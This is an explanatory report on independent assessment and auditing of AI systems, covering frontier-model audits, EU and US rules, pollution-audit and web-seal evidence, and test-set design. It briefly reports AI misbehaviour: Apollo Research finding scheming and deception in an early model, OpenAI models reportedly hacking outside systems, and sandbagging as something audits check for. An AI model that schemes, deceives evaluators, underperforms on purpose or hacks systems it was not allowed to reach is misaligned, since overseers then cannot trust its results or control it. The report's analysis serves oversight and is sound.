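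The threshold came from Anthropic's own safety policy, in which the company committed to applying stricter protections to any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The policy describes this threshold in words rather than as a number, so somebody has to judge whether test results amount to "significant" help.

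In one test, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use only ordinary internet resources, while another group could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders gave the control group's plans an average score of 25 per cent and the other group's plans 63 per cent. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and released it with the stricter protections as a precaution. Under the policy, the decision belonged to the chief executive and a senior colleague responsible for applying the policy.

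Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early version of the model. It found so much scheming and deception in its test scenarios that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further, judged that the problem was largely gone, and released the later version.

Apollo found something that any developer would have been reluctant to announce, and Anthropic published it. But Apollo had no power to withhold approval, and its advice concerned a version that customers never received. Anthropic itself judged that the problem had largely gone. A certifier would have had to examine the released version before certifying anything.

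Brundage and colleagues found that cards vary widely in how they describe outside involvement and often leave out the methods. A reader may learn that an outside group "tested" a model, but not how long the group had or whether it could switch off the filters that block dangerous requests.

### What the developer does better

Internal evaluation has some advantages over outside evaluation, because the developer has access that outsiders rarely get. Its staff can test a model during training, examine its internal workings, compare it with abandoned versions and ask the engineer who built the alarm rule why it works as it does. They can also act on a bad result the same day, while the model is still easy to change.

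The developer can also repeat tests more times than most outside evaluators can. Suppose a model produces working attack code in one of every 500 attempts, and the attempts are independent. An evaluator with time for 300 attempts has a chance of (1 − 1/500)³⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent, of seeing no working code. A developer that makes 3,000 attempts has about a 0.25 per cent chance of missing the problem, and can repeat the same attempts on next month's version.

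The weakness of internal assessment is that the developer may not act on the results. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model early so that a launch can go ahead. They also warn of groupthink, in which members of a close team stop voicing doubts. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, more internal testing would not have helped much, because the staff had already found the problem.

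For this reason, an outside assessor does not need to repeat the developer's work. It is often better for the developer to run the large test programme and for outsiders to check a sample of it, look for anything the developer left out, and report to someone other than the manager responsible for the launch date.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The value of such a check depends on its depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe the depth of audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, auditors take less of what the company tells them on trust.

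| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Example conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; practice that departs from the documents; concealment | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks |
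| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training logs; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | The auditors reproduced the company's ability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
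| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Hardware checks and logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even if it tried to evade them |

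At AAL-1, the auditors run their own tests on one system but rely on the company's written statements for most other facts, such as how it trained the model. Their conclusion gives little information about the company's other systems and goes out of date quickly.

AAL-2 auditors gather most of the evidence themselves. They rerun some of the company's tests, interview staff to see whether people follow the written procedures, and look for sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it could. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers are using. Rerunning only a sample can still miss problems. Suppose that a company reports 200 test results, ten of them cherry-picked, and that a rerun always exposes a cherry-picked result. An auditor who reruns 20 tests chosen at random has about a 66 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten, but may have no chance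 if the company chooses the 20.

AAL-3 is closer to permanent supervision than to an inspection. The auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them and track its use of computing power, because a large undisclosed training run would show up as missing computer time. AAL-4 borrows from arms-control treaty verification. It is meant to satisfy a reader who assumes that the company, or the country behind it, will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China might one day need it.

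The level describes the audit, not the company. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. If a company advertises "AAL-2" without the auditors' conclusions, its customers learn only how thorough the audit was.

The scale also combines duration, access and scope, which can vary independently. An auditor might get full access to a model for three weeks, or black-box access for three years, and neither arrangement fits a row of the table. Until the levels are defined more precisely, a reader should ask about each of the three separately.

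The paper's preference for auditing whole companies suits frontier developers better than it suits the supplier of the warehouse detector. A frontier developer has many models, some of which it uses only internally, and thieves who stole a model's files could run it without the filters that protect the public version. An accurate audit of the flagship product could miss both dangers. Testing the detector itself makes sense because its buyer mainly needs to know how often that one product misses people.

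Only AAL-1 has an established record. Brundage and colleagues call it the peak of current practice and count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among its first examples. METR is a non-profit evaluator that employs some of the paper's authors. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but both dates assume heavy investment and are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

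### Who must assess under Article 43

EU law determines who assesses a high-risk system, and in most cases it is the provider. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III of the AI Act, including education, employment and access to essential services, Article 43 prescribes internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration of conformity. No notified body takes part, so a company that sells software for screening job applicants can comply with the law without any outsider having tested it.

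The remaining area is biometrics, which includes remote identification of people and emotion recognition. Here the provider may choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover the Act's requirements for the system. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Applying EN 18286 alone does not qualify a provider for internal control, because that standard covers only quality management. If a provider has no standards or specifications to apply that cover the Act's requirements, self-certification of the kind that Autischer and colleagues tried on their emotion recogniser would not be enough.

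A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can obtain the training and test data, ask for more evidence and run its own tests. It can also demand access to the trained model if it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking the system. These powers are stronger than those of most commissioned evaluators, and the body can refuse the certificate.

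When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system, the public authority that supervises the market takes the place of the notified body. AI in a product that already has its own EU safety law, such as a medical device, generally goes through that law's assessment. Article 43 does not cover general-purpose models, which have separate rules.

The Commission lists notified bodies in a public database called NANDO. A provider that must use one needs a body whose entry names the AI Act and the right kind of system. Within Annex III, the supply of such bodies matters most for biometrics, where a provider cannot lawfully assess its own system without harmonised standards. It matters less in the other seven areas, although the Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to them.

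In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the UK government preferred to begin with professional certification or registration for individual assessors. The government thought it was too early to accredit AI assurance firms because the standards they would apply were still unsettled. Certifying or registering assessors may help a buyer choose one, but it does not require developers to hire one.

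### The White House Accord

The American government has chosen to ask AI companies to have their controls assessed, rather than require it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

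The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu describes it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to possible later laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

The signed text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

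An auditor hired in December may have to wait until the end of January to learn which minimum standards the controls should meet, and the company being audited will write those standards. The auditor's task is unclear. Under the September text, the auditor assesses whether controls work, but the White House statement, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has companies hiring one "to monitor model safety". Checking controls could mean reading records for a few weeks, while monitoring models would require continuing access to them.

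The accord requires no qualifications of assessors beyond independence, which it does not define. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also has no rule on conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. One could commission a three-week test through a customer account and the other a year-long audit with staff interviews, and both could report that they had hired an external auditor. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor similarly argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both have a commercial interest in stricter rules, but anyone can check the gap they describe against the four layers.

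Members of Congress have proposed going much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would formalise what the Trump administration already does in effect. If they are right, the voluntary testing arrangement already gives the government something close to a veto, without published criteria for using it.

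State law has done less to change who assesses machine-learning systems. As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any.

### Should outside assessment be compulsory?

The main argument for requiring outside assessment is that the developer profits from a favourable result, while other people bear much of the harm from a wrong one. A warehouse worker does not choose the detector on the truck, nor a job applicant the software that reads the application, and neither can negotiate for a better test. A voluntary system also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for audits while their rivals make the same claims for free. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders who assess several companies can spot a problem at one that another has already solved.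 That benefit shrinks if the companies with the most to hide opt out.

Opponents point to the cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Such sums are trivial for the largest developers, such as Anthropic, whose leaked prospectus, Basu reports, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. They could bankrupt a small firm. A detector supplier with annual sales of $2 million would spend at least 15 per cent of them on a single AAL-1 audit, but nobody has proposed that level of audit for such a supplier, and a laboratory test of one detector is a far smaller job. The cost is a good reason to match the assessment to the risk, but a poor one to exempt companies that can easily pay.

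The shortage of qualified people is a more serious difficulty. A good audit of a frontier developer needs specialists in machine learning, computer security, biology and corporate governance, and few organisations employ them all. If a law suddenly required thousands of audits, inexperienced firms would rush to supply them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms could share specialists through subcontracts and consortia, and they want an accreditation programme for frontier auditors. Starting with a few companies would also help. If each of the accord's six signatories needed ten auditors for six months, the work would come to 30 person-years, which is demanding but possible. Extending the same duty to every provider of high-risk AI in Europe would require many more assessors, and it would be sensible to wait until there are enough.

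Government agencies could do the assessments themselves, but they have trouble recruiting and keeping the same scarce specialists. Brundage and colleagues also worry about giving one institution too much control over AI. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in financial auditing. That model has had disasters, including Enron, and it depends on auditors being independent enough to displease their clients.

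Another objection is that the assessment methods are immature. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, acknowledges that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Compulsory audits might then give official approval to meaningless scores. The usual reply is that developers use the same immature methods on themselves. This is true, and if a test is bad, it is better for an outsider to say so in public than for the developer to rely on it in private. But the reply does not justify a compulsory pass mark. A legislature that wrote today's tests of dangerous abilities into law would encourage companies to train for those tests, and might find the law hard to change when better tests appeared.

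Companies also fear that their secrets will leak, since a model file could be worth billions to a competitor or a hostile state. Auditors in other industries work on the client's premises or on monitored computers, and this should be enough for most AAL-1 and AAL-2 work. The technology for deeper access is less ready. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but Brundage and colleagues report that it had been used only on small models not in commercial use.

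These objections justify a narrower duty than some advocates want, but not leaving the choice to developers. A reasonable law would require the largest developers to admit a qualified outsider, give that outsider enough access to check a random sample of internal tests, and let it publish its conclusions without the company's approval. The law would not set pass marks until there are tests good enough to justify them. Such tests already exist for systems whose errors anyone can count, such as the warehouse detector, and the law could require an outside laboratory to run them now.

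## Keeping the assessor independent

If a law required the supplier of the warehouse detector to use an outside laboratory, the supplier would normally still choose and pay the laboratory. A laboratory that fails too many products may lose clients to a more lenient one. Many professionals resist that kind of pressure, so the assessed company's control over the assessor may not change verdicts. The best evidence on whether it does comes from audits of factory pollution, where researchers could repeat the auditors' measurements.

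### Auditors the factory could not choose

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. The auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules included reasonable safeguards. The regulator approved the auditors and reviewed that approval every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their approval. But each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

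Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They chose about half the plants at random and changed the rules there in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
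- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. If the plants had really been aiming to stay just under the limit, the back-check readings would have clustered there too, but only 19 per cent fell in that range.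 Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

Under the new rules, that share fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when auditing a plant under the new rules. This suggests that the new scheme did not simply attract more honest auditors.

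Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The reductions came mostly from plants far above the limits, which had reason to fear an honest audit. The regulator usually threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their power, but it seldom did either to plants only slightly over.

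The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much payment alone matters. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An unchecked auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and a checked auditor who relies on plants for work still gains from a reputation for leniency. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, because the pollution auditors reported jumped when it began. The experiment does show that verdicts changed greatly once plants no longer controlled their auditors and somebody checked the auditors' work.

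### Who applies for a certificate

Gujarat's plants had to be audited, but most AI certification is voluntary, which introduces a problem economists call adverse selection. Just as people who expect to make a claim are keener to buy insurance, a supplier with something to hide may be keener to get a reassuring certificate. If the certifier checks little, such suppliers can end up overrepresented among its clients.

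Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, looked for this among about half a million popular websites. Some displayed a seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine, which certified websites' privacy practices for a fee. To judge which sites deserved trust, he used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a new email address to measure the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to check for spyware.

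| Group of sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy sites. A well-informed visitor should therefore have trusted a site less after seeing its seal. The result held when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

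TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. In ten years it had revoked two certificates, and it had not required a member to change anything in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Both charged the sites they certified (up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine), so payment by the client alone cannot explain why their results differed.

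Stricter checking is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is weak. Only three of BBBOnLine's 287 sites were untrustworthy, so the difference from uncertified sites could be chance. Edelman writes that BBBOnLine's advantage persisted among the more complex sites, but the estimate for them in his table is negative and also too uncertain to rely on. BBBOnLine later closed the privacy scheme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

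TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both statements are true, they don't affect the comparison, which concerns the sites that passed. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe assessed different things. For example, a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. This is reasonable, but it means the problem is partly that the seal misled visitors about what TRUSTe had assessed. Edelman also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

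### Who decides whether to publish

Even an honest auditor is of little use to the public if the client can withhold the report. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and they must post the results. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the company or the outcome, but the employer still hires the auditor.

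The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.70. American employment regulators have a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70, keep using the tool and still comply, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit does not cover age or disability, or establish whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

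For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a determined job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for other employers.

Nobody can tell how many of the remaining 373 were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. The study's title refers to the fact that outsiders can't tell compliance from non-compliance.

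The published reports were very favourable. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit the law required and then declined to post it. An employer may have good legal reasons to withhold an audit, since a poor ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 a day.

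Selective publication could produce this pattern even if every auditor were scrupulous. Suppose 100 audits find good ratios and 100 find bad ones, and employers post 40 of the good reports and one of the bad. The public sees 40 favourable reports out of 41 and concludes that hiring software is nearly free of bias.

The city did little to correct this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurate its compliance reviews were. The department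 had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to *Local Law 144 statistics*, a page from AI Audits USA, a vendor in this market. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The department has since promised more active enforcement.

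### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells software to help companies obtain security and privacy attestations, such as SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor gives an opinion on their controls. In March 2026, the anonymous writer deepdelver accused the start-up in *Delve* (2026) of inventing evidence and of writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarity between its clients' reports to standard industry templates.

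No court or regulator appears to have published a finding that confirms these allegations. Inc. reports that several clients announced they were moving to competitors, and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator quietly dropped the company, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). But clients and investors may leave to protect their own reputations whether or not an accusation is true.

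A buyer can guard against the alleged practice without knowing whether it happened. The buyer should contact the auditor named on a report, ask what evidence its staff examined and who drafted the conclusions, and check the auditor's licence or accreditation with the body that granted it.

### Remedies for conflicts of interest

The White House Accord does not define its auditors' independence. Desai, whose firm sells accredited assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, gives the example of an assessor that helps a developer design safety controls and then assesses them. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting work, meet minimum qualifications and submit to independent review. These rules are sensible, but the developer would still choose and pay its assessor.

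Accreditation, which Desai also favours where appropriate, gives assessors something to lose if they cut corners, but Gujarat's experience suggests it isn't enough on its own. Auditors in Gujarat needed official approval and could lose it, yet under the old rules they still misreported more than a quarter of readings. An accreditation body that only reviews an assessor's procedures and files could miss invented results, so it should also repeat some of the tests.

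Assigning auditors prevents companies from shopping for a lenient one, and the Gujarat experiment is good evidence that assignment works as part of a package of reforms. Paying auditors from a central fund complements assignment, because a client that paid its auditor directly could use the fee to put pressure on it. Governments could finance the fund with a levy on the companies that need audits. The main drawback of assignment is that each new auditor has to learn how the client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this takes a lot of effort, as it certainly would at a large AI developer.

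These would be radical changes. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors of frontier AI less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they propose standard terms of engagement to make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor.

They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to go easy on it, and one who has just left may be reviewing their former team's work. The case for cooling-off periods rests more on this reasoning than on measured results, and long ones would take scarce specialists out of a small field. A related safeguard in Gujarat, a three-year limit on serving the same plant, did not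 prevent widespread false reporting.

Oversight of the auditors has better support. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a body to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Evidence from Gujarat, which Duflo and colleagues call tentative, suggests that checks help even when nothing else changes. An audit firm's reports on plants under the old rules became more accurate when colleges had recently back-checked one of the firm's clients.

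Back-checks would be cheap for the warehouse detector. Suppose a laboratory hides 12 of the 13 misses in 6,000 recorded encounters, turning a clear failure into a pass. If another laboratory reruns a random 20 per cent of the recordings, the chance that it finds at least one hidden miss is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93 per cent. This works only if the first laboratory has kept all the recordings and somebody other than the supplier chooses which ones to rerun. Back-checks are the remedy to introduce first because they don't require a new way of paying for audits.

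### From chimneys and websites to AI

The Gujarat results should apply best to repeatable AI tests. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but the same version of a detector, run on the same recordings with the same settings, should give almost the same answers, so a large discrepancy would be hard to explain away. The results are a weaker guide to audits that depend on judgement. Two honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards against misuse are adequate, and there is no reference measurement for scoring their assessments or setting their pay.

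Random assignment was practical in Gujarat because there were dozens of audit firms and hundreds of broadly similar plants. Only a handful of organisations can audit a frontier developer, and they have few potential clients. An auditor with six clients of equal size would lose a sixth of its income if one left, so the pressure to please clients could be greater than in Gujarat. Random assignment would also change less if only two or three auditors were qualified.

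Truthful audits may not improve the safety of AI systems as much as they reduced pollution from factories in Gujarat, where the dirtiest plants faced closure. The accord creates no comparable penalty, and New York's law allows an employer to keep using a tool with a poor impact ratio. Honest reports would still help buyers who read them and can choose another supplier.

Edelman's study was not an experiment, so it cannot show that charging applicants makes a certifier lax. Its warning about adverse selection applies most clearly to AI certificates that a bad supplier can get as easily as a good one. A detector that misses one person in 100 would miss about 60 in a test of 6,000 encounters, so its maker has little reason to pay for an honest test that allows at most one miss in 1,000. The maker might well pay for a certificate that depends only on written policies and tidy records.

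The buyer of a warehouse detector can choose the laboratory and pay it directly without waiting for reform, and can negotiate to deduct the cost from the purchase price. The laboratory's next contract then no longer depends on pleasing the supplier, and the buyer sees the report even if the detector fails. If the buyer also controls the laboratory's work, these benefits remain, but the result is a second-party assessment and not a certificate.

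## Building a test set that supports the claim

The buyer's laboratory can be competent, honest and independent of the supplier and still test the wrong thing. If it recorded all 6,000 of the detector's encounters in one bright aisle on a quiet morning, a result of one miss is weak evidence of how the detector performs in the rest of the warehouse. For the test to support the claim, the laboratory has to define the population of cases, draw a sample, label it, set quotas for subgroups, keep the cases secret from the supplier, and check that the test itself works.

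### Defining and sampling the cases

The intended use determines the population. For the detector, the population is every encounter with a person standing or walking within 8 metres of a truck, in the kind of warehouse and lighting the certificate specifies. The laboratory has to settle details such as whether someone half hidden behind a rack counts, and whether a worker who stays near the truck for a minute is one encounter or several.

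A detector's miss rate depends on the mix of cases, so the choice of test cases can determine whether it passes. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 10,000 people in plain view but 1 in 200 of those who are partly hidden. If 2 per cent of the people in the test set are partly hidden, the expected miss rate is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.005, or about 1 in 5,000, which is well within the limit of 1 in 1,000. In a crowded warehouse where 30 per cent of people are partly hidden, the same detector misses about 1 in 640, which is well outside the limit.

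Once it has a definition, the laboratory should list the sites, shifts and aisles and choose recordings from them at random, rather than use whatever footage the supplier has. It should not collect encounters from the detector's own alarm log, because the log contains only people the detector detected. The test would include none of its misses, and the detector would score 100 per cent. The laboratory needs another way to find encounters, such as tags worn by the workers or reviewers who watch the full recordings. It also needs many different people. If the 6,000 encounters involve the same ten workers, each worker appears in about 600 on average, and the results for any one worker will largely repeat each other.

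### Labels and quotas

Each recording needs a label for whether a person was there. At least two people should label it without seeing the detector's output, with a third to settle disagreements. Small labelling errors matter a great deal when the system under test is very accurate. If labellers mark a person who wasn't there in one of every 200 recordings, 6,000 recordings will contain 30 such errors, and a perfect detector will be scored with 30 misses.

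To correct labelling errors, the laboratory must recheck every apparent miss and a random sample of the other recordings, including those labelled empty, where the labellers and the detector may have overlooked the same person. If it rechecks only the misses, its corrections can only help the supplier.

Random sampling leaves few cases from rare groups, even in a very large test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Patients developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, during 7,401 of these visits, but only 198 of those patients were Asian. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, more than 100,000 visits included just 30 Asian patients with sepsis.

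A quota sets a minimum number of cases for each group that matters. Suppose 5 per cent of people in the warehouse wear dark coats, and the laboratory collects 3,000 encounters with them and 3,000 with everyone else. The detector misses the person in six of the dark-coat encounters and in none of the others. Weighted by how common dark coats are, the overall miss rate is 0.05 × 0.2 per cent, or 0.01 per cent, which is well under the limit. The miss rate for people in dark coats is 0.2 per cent, twice the limit. The report should give both figures. The size of the quota depends on the pass threshold. Filling it can be laborious, especially in biometrics, where laboratories have to recruit the people they test.

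### The sepsis model that did worse elsewhere

The hospital visits come from a long-running dispute over a model that Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software, released in 2018. The model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis so that staff can start treatment early. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

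An outside validation in 2021 put the figure at 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* recounts that the model caught only 33 per cent of patients with sepsis, and that 12 per cent of those it flagged had the condition. The meta-analysis pooled three outside studies and arrived at 0.65, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range for individual results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's figures were therefore attainable, but they described a few sites, and a hospital that relied on them was assuming that its own patients and records were similar.

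Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. The model generalised poorly to other hospitals, and the developers had compared its predictions with outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model can end up predicting what the doctor already suspects. A test that counts such predictions as successes exaggerates how much warning the model gives.

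The proportion of sick patients in the test set also affects how many of a model's alerts are right. Take a model that catches 60 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other patients. In a test set of 1,000 patients, half of them with sepsis, it flags 300 correctly and 50 wrongly, so 86 per cent of its alerts are right. In a hospital where 40 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, it flags 24 correctly and 96 wrongly, so only 20 per cent are right. A developer who balances the test set for convenience and advertises the 86 per cent figure would mislead hospitals where sepsis is less common.

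Epic rebuilt the model in 2022 with a different method and let hospitals tune it on their own past patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Wong and colleagues tested the new version at their four health systems, using patients seen after each system had installed it.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
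|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

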